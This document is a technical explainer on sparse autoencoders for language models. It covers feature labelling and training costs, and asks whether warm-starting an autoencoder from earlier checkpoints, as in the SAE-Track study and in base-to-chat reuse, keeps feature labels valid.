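# Warm-starting sparse autoencoders from earlier model checkpoints

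## Sparse autoencoders, their feature labels and what they cost to train

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions, which researchers call features. People or other language models write a short label for each feature, such as "Arabic script" or "legal language". An SAE fits one saved version of one model (a checkpoint), but developers keep changing their models, both during months of pretraining and when they turn a base model into a chat assistant. To warm-start an SAE for a new checkpoint, researchers copy the old SAE's weights and train them further on that checkpoint, instead of starting from random weights. The features keep their numbers, so feature 4,217 in the old SAE has a successor with the same number in the new one. Whether the old label still fits that successor matters because labels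 cost money to make and people build tools on them.

### Activations and the trouble with single neurons

A transformer language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Most of the SAEs relevant here read the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) explains that because early layers affect later ones only through this sum, a small error in it can hurt the model's predictions more than a large error in the output of one layer.

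Labelling single neurons, the individual units in a layer, rarely works because they are often polysemantic, meaning that no short description covers them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That paper and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) both suggest superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a model stores far more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of many neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has room for thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and these interfere little if only a few are in use on any token. An SAE is meant to recover the combination of neurons that represents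 each concept.

### From activation to features and back

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation x, a vector of d numbers, into a much longer vector z of n numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns z back into an estimate x̂ of the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take the following version from Bricken and colleagues as their baseline:

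z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b and c are vectors of constants (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Feature number i is row i of E together with column i of D. The row, with its bias, determines on which tokens the feature fires and how strongly: its firing pattern. The column is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

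L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) hold every column of D at length one, as is common. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match.

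In a toy example, the activation is x = (4, 4), the dictionary has four features, and b = (1, −1), so x − b = (3, 5). The rows of E equal the columns of D, which are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Multiplying each row with (3, 5) gives 3, 5, 5.8 and −3. Adding c = (−4, −4, −1, −1) gives −1, 1, 4.8 and −4, and ReLU leaves z = (0, 1, 4.8, 0), so features 2 and 3 fire. The decoder adds 1 × (0, 1) and 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to b, giving x̂ = (3.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.058 and the loss is 0.098.

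Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, the TopK SAE, which drops c and the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of E(x − b), sets the rest to zero, and trains on the squared error alone. With the matrices above and k = 1, only feature 3 stays active, at 5.8, and the squared error is 0.36. A TopK SAE trained separately would learn different weights. TopK lets the experimenter set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ, and it removes the penalty that shrinks all strengths towards zero. However, a feature can become inactive on a token because another feature has grown stronger, even if its own encoder row hasn't changed, which matters for warm starts. The Gemma Scope SAEs avoid this by using JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets the feature to zero below it.

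### How well an SAE fits

Three measures recur in this literature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and the sums run over many tokens. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, a perfect one 1. L0 is the average number of features active per token; for the single token of the toy case it is 2 with ReLU and 1 with TopK. The two belong together, since reconstruction gets easier the more features may fire. A warm-started SAE that beats one trained from scratch on explained variance, at a higher L0, has shown little.

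To measure the spliced loss, researchers replace the activations at the SAE's layer with the SAE's reconstructions and test how well the language model still predicts the next token. They usually report the increase in loss over the intact model. Some instead report the fraction of loss "recovered", where 0% is the loss when all activations at that layer are removed. Gao and colleagues object that removing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, but GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

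Explained variance also depends on which tokens are included, because a few activation vectors with extremely large norms can dominate the sums. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the public SAE collections Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen Scope filters out activations whose norm exceeds an unspecified cut-off. This makes explained variance hard to compare between collections, and also between two checkpoints if the filter removes different tokens in each.

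### How a feature gets its label

Training yields directions without any words attached. To label a feature, someone runs the model and the SAE over a large sample of text, picks out the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this step MaxAct. With thousands or millions of features, the reader is nowadays mostly another language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline:

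1. Record where every feature fires over 10 million tokens of text.
2. For each feature, show Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, together with new passages, and ask which of them make the feature fire (detection) or which have the right tokens marked (fuzzing).

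A feature's label depends on which passages it is based on. Paulo and colleagues find that using only the strongest examples leads to crisp descriptions that miss much of the weaker firing, whereas using examples from the whole range can lead to vague ones. Strong and weak firing differ widely in the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues describe: above a strength of 5, 98% of the tokens on which it fires are Arabic script, but at the faintest level only 25% are. A label thus mostly describes a feature's strongest firing. After a model update, the strongest firing may stay the same while the rest changes, and the same top passages would again suggest the same label.

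Many labels also never go through step 3. *SAGE* (2025) criticises single-pass labels for this, and for missing features that fire on several unrelated patterns. The method does not work for a few features. Paulo and colleagues mention one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it.

Bricken and colleagues call their Arabic-script feature A/1/3450, which means feature 3450 from SAE training run 1 on model A. A feature number identifies a feature only within its own model and run. For example, they found a closely similar feature, numbered 1334, in the SAE for a second model that differed from the first only in the random seed that set its starting weights.

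Different uses of labelled features depend on different parts of the SAE. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder column to the activation while the model generates text, for example to make it more or less likely to refuse; Shu and colleagues list toxicity, sycophancy and emotion among other targets. Monitoring feeds the strength of chosen features to a classifier or an alarm, so it depends on the encoder rows and a threshold. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, replaces TopK after training with a single threshold for all features, so that each feature's strength can be computed without the others. Circuit analysis traces how features in one layer drive features in later layers, and needs the encoder rows and decoder columns of many features at once. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have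 life history. And we should care*, treat firing pattern and decoder direction as separate properties, which can drift at different speeds during pretraining. An update could therefore spoil a steering vector but leave the monitor for the same feature intact, or the reverse.

### When the model changes

Further training changes the weights below the layer the SAE reads, so the same token produces a different activation. Suppose that in the toy case x moves from (4, 4) to (5, 3). The old SAE now computes z = (0, 0, 4.6, 0), and the squared error rises from 0.04 to 1.64. Feature 2 has stopped firing on this token, so its label no longer covers a case it used to cover. A real model may also learn new concepts that have no column in the dictionary.

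There are three ways to deal with this. **Frozen reuse** applies the old SAE to the new checkpoint without changing its weights. Each feature keeps its number and direction, though its firing pattern may shift, as happened above. Anything new in the model goes into the reconstruction error.

**A warm start** initialises the SAE with the old weights and trains it on activations from the new checkpoint. Xu and colleagues do this in a chain, starting the first SAE from random weights and each later one from its predecessor. OpenAI's monitoring study used a single warm start, training its SAE first on activations from the GPT-4o base model and then on those from ChatGPT-4o in conversations. Each feature keeps its number, but its meaning can shift with every training step. Because features that never fire waste capacity, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of these dead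 features to fit badly reconstructed data. If a warm start includes such resets, which are common in SAE training, feature 4,217 may come to represent something unrelated to its old label.

Training from scratch starts from new random weights, so the feature numbers are arbitrary. To find the old feature 4,217, researchers have to search the new SAE for it, for instance by comparing firing patterns, as Stecher and colleagues do between their independently trained SAEs.

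### What it costs

The cost of an SAE for a new checkpoint is roughly

cost = T × (M + U) + n × ℓ

with T the number of training tokens, M the cost of running the language model on one token, U the cost of one SAE update per token, n the number of features and ℓ the cost of a label.

The number of training tokens, T, varies enormously. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million. *DLM-Scope* (2026), an academic project on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, used 150 million per SAE. *PULSE* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for M, the computation needed to run the model, of two floating-point operations per parameter for each token, or 5.2 billion per token for Gemma 2 2B. U, the computation needed to update the SAE, grows with the dictionary. An SAE with n features trained on activations of width d has about 2 ×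 n × d weights, and an update takes around six operations per weight, counting the backward pass as twice the forward one. For Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304, an update takes 0.45 billion operations per token with 16,384 features and 29 billion with a million, more than five times as many as running the model. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) repeats a remark by Sharkey and colleagues that an SAE can have more parameters than the model it is trained on. The million-feature SAE here has 4.8 billion parameters, while Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion. Larger dictionaries also need more tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number required for convergence on GPT-4 grew as n to the power 0.65, so doubling the features about triples the total computation for updates.

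All this applies to one layer, but SAEs are usually trained separately for each layer, and often at several places within it, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) stresses. One run of the model produces activations for all layers, and these can be stored. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, even at about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B. But stored activations are out of date once the model is updated, so a warm start incurs M again for every token it uses.

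Testing feature labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features. Scoring them with Llama 70B cost $676 per 100,000 features for fuzzing and $588 for detection, or about $12,600 per million for both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing 540 features cost $5 and scoring them cost $45. An agent that tests and revises its own hypotheses costs $0.006 per feature with a small model and under $0.13 with frontier models, according to *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026).

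| | Tokens from the new checkpoint | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reuse | a test sample | old ones, valid if they pass a test |
| Warm start | part of a full training budget | old ones, valid if they pass a test |
| Training from scratch | a full training budget | all new |

Published savings from warm starts usually count only tokens or training steps. Xu and colleagues, for example, say that each later SAE takes under one-twentieth of the steps. How much money this saves depends on the rest of the cost formula. If we assume that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, training 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B on 4 billion tokens costs about $23, and writing and scoring their labels costs about $210. Using one-twentieth of the tokens but redoing all the labels then lowers the total cost by about 9%. For a model with a hundred times as many parameters, training costs about $2,080, and the same cut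 in tokens lowers the total by 86%.

A warm start can also reduce labeling costs if the old labels still apply. Reusing them untested saves nearly the whole labeling cost, while scoring each one again on the new checkpoint saves only the cost of writing them, which is less than 2% of the labeling cost. There are cheaper tests. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a method that compares text embeddings of labels and passages costs $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores agree much less well with human judges than fuzzing scores do, with a rank correlation of 0.32 against 0.69.

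## One dictionary continued through a model's pretraining

Xu and colleagues named their chain of warm starts SAE-Track and ran it through the whole pretraining of five small language models. Three are Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The other two are GPT-2 replications from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Most of the published detail concerns the residual stream just before layer 4 of Pythia-410M. The chain starts at a model with random weights and ends at the fully trained one, so a feature has to persist through a much larger change than most model updates would cause.

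### How the chain runs

Pythia-410M has 154 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 153. Checkpoint 0 is the untrained model. Checkpoints 1 to 10 come after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 training steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

The first SAE trains on checkpoint 0 with a full token budget. Each later SAE starts from the previous SAE's weights and trains on the next checkpoint with a much smaller budget. It needs only those weights and that checkpoint, so a developer could run the chain while the language model is still training.

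An SAE first trained at checkpoint 0 gets its feature indices from a model that has learned nothing. It still finds some features, because even a transformer with random weights produces similar activations for the same token in similar contexts. These features respond to single tokens, and the rest of the dictionary is noise. Features that the model learns later have to take over dictionary entries first fitted to the untrained model's activations.

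A chain of warm starts is an attempt to fit every checkpoint well while keeping the same feature numbering throughout. Training one SAE on the finished model and applying it to earlier checkpoints would be simpler. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, but with dictionaries trained on the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into scores for the next token, instead of on activations. The dictionary fitted to the final snapshot failed on early checkpoints. Separate dictionaries for 32 snapshots reconstructed their own snapshots but had no common numbering.

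### The continuity bound

The chain can only be cheap if the activations change little between one SAE and the next. Xu and colleagues support this with a small theorem. Let x_t be the activation of one token, in one context and at one layer, after t training steps, and let Θ_t be the weights of all the layers below. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The gradient of the training loss with respect to these weights never has a norm above G.
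- The activation is Lipschitz continuous in the weights with constant L, meaning that moving the weights by a distance δ moves the activation by at most L × δ.

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step subtracts η times the gradient g from the weights. Hence

‖Θ_t − Θ_{t−1}‖ = η‖g‖ ≤ ηG

‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ ≤ L‖Θ_t − Θ_{t−1}‖ ≤ ηLG

For any tolerance ε, a learning rate below ε/(LG) keeps the change per step under ε. This follows directly from the Lipschitz assumption. The published proof instead uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which makes the result look approximate.

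The bound also limits how much the features of a frozen SAE can change. If the activation moves by at most ε, a feature's strength changes by at most ε times the length of its encoder row. In the toy example of the last section, where the rows have length one, the activation moved by 1.41 and the two active features weakened by 0.2 and 1, both less than 1.41. Small changes in the activations can therefore switch off weakly active features, while strongly active ones stay on.

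However, the theorem covers a single training step, and no two SAEs after checkpoint 2 are that close together. Adding up k steps gives

‖x_{t+k} − x_t‖ ≤ kηLG

Consecutive SAEs are 1,000 training steps apart from checkpoint 11 to checkpoint 33, and 5,000 steps apart after that. Suppose that one step can change an activation of length 10 by at most 0.001. If every step pushes the activation in the same direction, which is the worst case, the change reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and 5, half the activation's length, after 5,000. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the change would grow with the square root of the number of steps and come to about 0.07 after 5,000. Where real training falls between these two cases has to be measured, and Xu and colleagues do not estimate L or G.

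The theorem's other weak assumption is that training uses plain gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Each step can then move a weight by up to roughly η, even if its gradient is small. With P weights below the layer, the length of the step can approach η√P, regardless of G. The limit over k steps becomes about kηL√P, which still grows with the gap, but a bounded gradient no longer makes it small. Xu and colleagues concede that real training may deviate from their idealised assumption, and they offer the theorem as motivation.

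Even a perfect version of the bound would limit only how far the language model's activations move, not how far the SAE's weights move when it is trained on the new activations. Small changes in the activations can lead to large changes in the weights. In *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), two SAEs started from the same weights and saw the same data, except that in one run the first batch differed by a relative change of 10⁻⁷. At the end of training, agreement between the two dictionaries was only 64.7%, close to the 66.0% found when every batch carried such a change. Apparently the first steps from random weights decide which features an SAE will have. This is probably an argument for warm starts, since a copied SAE is already past those steps, but the experiment did not include one.

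### What the series costs

For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues give the schedule as two Python ranges, which cover every checkpoint from 0 to 32 and then every fifth one from 33 to 148 (step 138,000). The second range excludes its end value, 153, but their results refer throughout to an SAE for checkpoint 153, the finished model. Since 153 is next in the sequence, the end value in the code is probably one too low. The printed schedule gives 57 SAEs, or 58 with checkpoint 153.

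| Checkpoints | SAEs | Tokens per SAE | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| 1–4 | 4 | 5 million | 20 million |
| 5–32 | 28 | 15 million | 420 million |
| 33–148 | 24 | 15 million | 360 million |
| Whole chain | 57 | | 1.1 billion |
| All from scratch | 57 | 300 million | 17.1 billion |

The chain uses 15.5 times fewer tokens than training every SAE from scratch, a saving of 94%. Including checkpoint 153 brings the totals to 1.115 billion tokens for the chain and 17.4 billion from scratch, which hardly changes the ratio. The often-quoted figure of one-twentieth of the from-scratch tokens is right for each SAE trained on 15 million tokens, and the four SAEs that use the fewest tokens need only a sixtieth. The series as a whole saves slightly less than one-twentieth would suggest because the first SAE has to be trained in full.

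The 15.5-fold saving in tokens assumes that an SAE trained from scratch really needs 300 million. That figure is normal. *pythia-410m-saes-x32-l1-adaptive*, a public set of SAEs for all 24 layers of the same model, also used 300 million tokens per layer, for dictionaries of 32,768 features. But Xu and colleagues deliberately train for longer than the loss requires, because Bricken and colleagues had found that this improves the features. The chain uses an average of 19 million tokens for each of its 57 SAEs, so it saves tokens as long as an SAE from scratch needs more than that. If 50 million were enough, the saving would shrink to a factor of 2.6.

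A developer who wants an SAE only for the finished model is better off training one from scratch, which takes 300 million tokens, than running the chain, which takes 1.1 billion. The chain is worthwhile for people who want the whole series of SAEs. Brief retraining after fine-tuning is different because the developer usually already has the first SAE, which takes the most training.

For a model of this size, the token savings are worth little money. The highest feature number in the published examples is 65,338, which suggests a dictionary of 65,536 features, or 64 times the width of the activations. By the rules of thumb in the last section, an SAE update and a run of the model each take about 0.8 billion operations per token. At 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, training the chain of warm-started SAEs costs about $2, and training all 57 SAEs from scratch costs about $28. Writing and scoring labels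 costs about $840 for one such dictionary, or $48,000 for all 57. The chain therefore saves about $26 on training. It could also save tens of thousands of dollars on labels, but only if the labels stay accurate from one SAE to the next.

### What happened to the features

To find out what a feature means at each stage, Xu and colleagues followed fixed feature numbers through the series and compared the texts on which each fired most strongly. They distinguish token-level features, which fire mostly on one particular token, such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on a range of tokens with related meanings. For example, a concept-level feature for user authentication fires on both the word "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". Weak concept-level features fall in between and cover the variants of one word. Feature 5464, for instance, fires on "utilize", "utilized"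 and "utilizing".

Token-level features exist at every checkpoint, including the untrained model, while concept-level features appear only as the model learns. Xu and colleagues describe three phases. In the initialisation and warm-up phase, there are token-level features and noise. In the emergent phase, concept-level features form and the noise recedes. In the convergent phase, both types of feature settle.

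Individual feature numbers developed differently across these phases. The following examples come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M, and checkpoints 15 to 21 correspond to steps 5,000 to 11,000.

| Feature | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoints 15–21 | Checkpoint 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61632 | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| 20242 | "firm", in both senses | mostly companies, with a firm mattress among them | companies only |
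| 40671 | "ignorance" | "Function" in code, and the French word "graisse" | "Function" in code |
| 30867 | words beginning with "Cat", such as Cataldo and Catalonia | Catalan, Louisa, Louisianans | Spanish names such as Luis and Fernando |
| 36072 | no clear pattern | "compelling", among unrelated text | "compelling" and "credible" |
| 58153 | no clear pattern | laboratory and gene terms | the specimen code BMRP |

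Feature 61632 is an example of maintaining, in which a feature fires on the same token throughout pretraining. Features 40671 and 30867 are examples of shifting, in which a token-level feature switches to another token or comes to represent a concept. Features 36072 and 58153 are examples of grouping, in which an initially noisy feature becomes meaningful. Xu and colleagues treat feature 20242 separately, as a case where a token has several meanings and its feature narrows to the most prominent one.

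In the table, one old label clearly holds up and others fail in different ways. The label written for feature 61632 at checkpoint 0 still fits the final model. The label "ignorance" for feature 40671 becomes false, even though the feature keeps its number and each SAE inherited its weights from the one before. The label "the word firm" for feature 20242 fails in a way that is harder to notice. The final model's strongest examples all contain the word, so the label appears correct when tested on them, but the feature no longer fires strongly on firm beds or firm threats. Features that began as noise have no early label.

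Warm starts are better judged by how features change from checkpoints 15–21 onward than by how they change from checkpoint 0, since hardly anyone would label an untrained model's features and build a monitor on them. Some features still changed in that later period. Feature 30867 went from Catalan and Louisiana to Spanish given names, and feature 40671 lost its French word. It is not clear from the study how common such later changes are. Xu and colleagues sorted 256 randomly chosen features into their patterns, but each pattern describes the whole path from the untrained to the finished model, so a shift at step 8 counts the same as a shift at step 100,000. A concept-level feature that turned into a different concept halfway through pretraining would have no category of its own, because they define shifting as starting from a token-level feature.

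They also give reasons not to expect to track every early feature. Activations that were distinct at first can merge while concepts are forming. The checkpoints are too far apart for the continuity argument to hold strictly, particularly where they are sparse. And an SAE learns only some of many possible features, so even two training runs on the same activations can learn different ones.

### The progress measure

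Reading top texts by hand is subjective, so Xu and colleagues added a number, the feature formation progress measure. It is meant to show whether features form suddenly or gradually. For feature i it works like this:

1. Take the SAE of the final checkpoint and find the 25 tokens, each with its context, on which feature i fires most strongly. This set, D_i, stays fixed.
2. Run an earlier checkpoint t of the language model on the same texts and collect the activations of these 25 tokens.
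3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which makes 300 pairs, and average.
4. Subtract the same average for a set of randomly chosen tokens.

M_i(t) is the mean similarity among feature i's activations at checkpoint t minus the mean similarity among random activations. Suppose a feature has only three top tokens, whose activations at an early checkpoint are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The pairwise similarities are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.47. If random tokens have a mean similarity of 0.2 at both checkpoints, M_i(t) is 0.27. At a later checkpoint, the second activation has moved to (0.8, 0.6) and the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96. M_i(t) has risen to 0.59 because the three activations are now closer together, as the activations of one feature should be.

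On Pythia-410M, token-level features started high and stayed there. Concept-level features started low, rose and levelled off, and weak features were in between. Most curves were smooth, so Xu and colleagues conclude that features form gradually. They also applied the calculation to the SAE's output, replacing each token's activation with its full list of feature strengths, and found the same trends with two other similarity measures suited to sparse lists.

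This is decent evidence about how the language model learns, but it has little bearing on whether a feature number refers to the same feature across checkpoints. The activation version uses only the final checkpoint's SAE, to choose the 25 tokens, and does the rest with the language model, so its curves would be the same without the earlier SAEs. The version based on feature strengths does use each checkpoint's SAE, but it compares whole lists of strengths, so the score can be high when the 25 tokens all activate some common set of features that does not include feature i. Neither version tests whether feature 4,217 at checkpoint 60 fires on the same tokens as feature 4,217 at the final checkpoint. The overlap between the two firing patterns would measure this, and the SAE series contains everything needed to compute it.

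### Directions that keep moving

Decoder columns are easier to compare between SAEs because the warm start keeps them in order. Xu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each feature's column at every checkpoint and its column at the final one. Early in pretraining, the similarities varied widely and were mostly low. For a typical feature, the similarity stayed roughly level at first, rose quickly, and then flattened out at a high level, which matches the three phases.

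Some of this rise is inevitable, because the similarity is exactly 1 at the final checkpoint by definition. The flattening is more informative. If a column of fixed length had wandered at a steady rate, its similarity would have climbed fastest just before the end. So the columns did slow down, although the later SAEs were also much further apart in training steps.

Xu and colleagues call a feature formed from the checkpoint where it reaches the meaning it keeps until the end. More surprisingly, the ten randomly chosen columns whose paths they plotted kept moving noticeably after this point. The direction that represents a concept can therefore change while the concept stays recognisable. A steering vector extracted from feature 4,217 at an earlier checkpoint would then be outdated even though the feature's label was still correct, and it would be better to take the column again from the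 newest SAE.

Features may still often change their meaning after they have settled. Whether a feature has "formed" is determined by looking back from the final checkpoint, so a feature that fires on one concept for 50,000 steps and then switches to another counts as formed only after the switch. By definition, no feature can lose its meaning after formation. Researchers labelling features in the middle of pretraining don't have the final checkpoint, so they cannot know which of their labels belong to formed features.

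### Does the chain produce ordinary SAEs?

Xu and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they trained an SAE on checkpoint 153 from random weights and compared it with the last SAE of the chain. The two had similar loss, squared error, explained variance and L0, but the warm-started SAE reached those values much faster. This supports the calculation above, since the chain reduces training without worsening reconstruction or increasing the number of active features.

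Similar curves don't show which features a dictionary has learned, because very different dictionaries can reach the same scores. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report this as their main finding in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they retrained an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B from a different random seed, only 30% of the features reappeared. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type used in SAE-Track, were more stable than TopK ones but also differed between seeds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on spliced loss. A chain with similar curves may therefore have kept many features of the untrained model or replaced them all.

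Testing whether warm-starting changes which features an SAE learns would require three SAEs for the final checkpoint: one from the chain and two trained from scratch with different seeds. Their features could be matched by firing correlation, which Stecher and colleagues use across seven checkpoints. If the chain's SAE shared about as many features with a from-scratch SAE as the two from-scratch SAEs shared with each other, warm-starting would have had no visible effect on the dictionary. A much lower match rate would mean that the chain's SAE had kept old features.

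In the other control, Xu and colleagues started from the final checkpoint's SAE and trained it on successively earlier checkpoints. They wanted to rule out the possibility that early SAEs use up the dictionary's capacity, leaving too little room for complex features that the model learns later. This cannot happen in the same way in the backward run, because the dictionary begins with the finished model's concepts. The progress measure and the similarities of the decoder columns looked much the same as in the forward run, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the convergence is a property of the model's features and not a product of the forward order.

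That addresses the concern about capacity fairly well. But each SAE in the backward run also inherits its weights from a neighbour, so if warm starts hold features in place regardless of what the model does, the plots from the two runs would agree anyway. The activation version of the progress measure could hardly have differed between the runs, since it depends on the SAEs only through the choice of the top tokens. Comparing individual features across the runs could still have shown whether they depend on inheritance. Suppose the backward chain started from the last SAE of the forward one, and both chains pass through checkpoint 60, one coming from checkpoint 0 and the other from checkpoint 153. If feature 4,217 depends on the model alone, its two versions should fire on the same tokens. If they fire on different tokens, the feature depends on the history of the dictionary. Xu and colleagues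 do not report this comparison.

SAE-Track also lacks a control for the drift of the decoder columns. Between one SAE and the next, the language model changes, but the SAE also trains on another 15 million tokens, and that alone can move its weights. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release that accompanies an anonymous paper on fine-tuning, retrains the SAE with the same recipe on activations from an unchanged model, so any movement must come from the retraining. It repeats this with 12 seeds per layer, and also chains seven of these null steps to imitate a series of checkpoints. The equivalent for SAE-Track would be to keep training the last SAE on checkpoint 153 for several rounds of 15 million tokens. If the columns of formed features moved as far in those rounds as they do between real checkpoints, the drift after formation would come from SAE training, and the model's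 own directions might not have moved.

### Where tracking breaks down

The chain ran into serious trouble in one of the five models, the smaller GPT-2 replication. Early in its pretraining, the activations of all tokens came to point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1, which Xu and colleagues call feature collapse. This distorts the progress measure, which subtracts the similarity between random tokens as a baseline. With a baseline of 0.98, the measure cannot exceed 0.02. More seriously, the SAEs fail to preserve the properties of their features around the collapse, and tracking becomes unstable. Xu and colleagues advise analysing only the checkpoints after the collapse, which still cover most of pretraining. They suspect that the model's optimisation settings caused it. Anyone using warm starts could guard against this problem by checking the mean similarity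 between random activations at each new checkpoint before trusting a dictionary inherited across it.

Xu and colleagues also leave dead features out of all their analyses, along with features that fire only very rarely or weakly. This is reasonable for studying how features form. But someone reusing old labels loses one whenever its feature stops firing after an update, and the published patterns do not include these losses.

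People assigned the meanings by reading each feature's strongest examples, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 revision is subjective and does not scale. They suggest automatic labelling with language models instead. Relying on the strongest examples also means that "maintaining" describes only a feature's strongest activations, where changes show up last. With scored labels, they could have measured at each checkpoint how well the previous label still predicted the feature's firing, and reported a rate in addition to the examples in the table above.

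The size of the models is also a limitation. The largest has 1.4 billion parameters, and hardly any developers of current open models publish the intermediate checkpoints that outsiders would need to study larger ones. According to a survey by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have no published intermediate checkpoints, while the OLMo models, with up to 13 billion parameters, have roughly a thousand or more. Developers of large models could run the chain on their own checkpoints. Xu and colleagues suggest doing this during training, to catch unsafe features while they are still forming, and extending it to fine-tuning, but they tried neither.

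The SAE-Track paper describes the method as "a study tool rather than an engineering evaluation framework", and it is not meant to enforce strict consistency in tracking features.

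## From a base model to its fine-tuned version: reuse unchanged or retrain briefly

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. Often someone has already trained an SAE on the base model, and the developer can apply that SAE to the chat model unchanged or retrain it briefly.

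### Three base models and their chat versions

The first clear result came in July 2024, when four interpretability researchers tested whether every fine-tuned model needs its own SAE. They used the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. For each of the six models, they trained an SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books and code. Then they swapped the SAEs within each pair and tested them on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

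For Mistral-7B, splicing the base SAE into the chat model gave nearly the same loss as splicing in the chat model's own SAE, although the base SAE needed more active features per token to reach it. The chat model's loss on this text was 1.70 when intact and 10.37 with the activations at the SAE's layer set to zero. The Qwen pair gave similar results.

Reusing the base model's SAE unchanged failed on Gemma. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma's weights far more than it usually changes a model's weights, and the group thinks this explains the failure. A developer can compare the base and fine-tuned weights first, since this doesn't require an SAE.

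In all the models, frozen reuse also failed on a small number of tokens with extremely long activation vectors. For Mistral-7B, the cutoff was about three times the average length, which 0.19% of tokens exceeded in the base model and 0.22% in the chat model. Fine-tuning also changed which tokens these were. In the base version of Qwen, all of them were the beginning-of-text token, but in the chat version only 29% were, and the rest were other tokens in the first ten positions. In both versions of Mistral, many of them were newlines.

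These few tokens matter because the error depends on squared length. If 0.2% of the activations are 30 times as long as the others, their total squared length is 1.8 times that of all the others combined, and an SAE that misses them scores badly even if it reconstructs the rest well. The group therefore left them out of these comparisons, but someone who steers or monitors a chat model on every token can't do that.

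### Five million tokens instead of 800 million

To repair the extreme tokens, the group continued training the Mistral base SAE, which had about 131,000 features, on activations from the chat model.

| | From scratch | Continued from the base SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 million | 5 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 256 |
| Weight updates | about 195,000 | about 19,500 |
| Learning rate | standard | the same, rising linearly over the first 5% of training and falling to zero over the last 20% |
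| L1 coefficient | raised gradually at the start | the same final value from the first step |

The continued SAE trained on 160 times fewer tokens but received only ten times fewer weight updates, because its batches were much smaller. Gradually raising the L1 coefficient protects randomly initialized features from being switched off before they learn anything, but features copied from a trained SAE don't need that protection. The group did not tune any of these settings and suspected that better ones exist.

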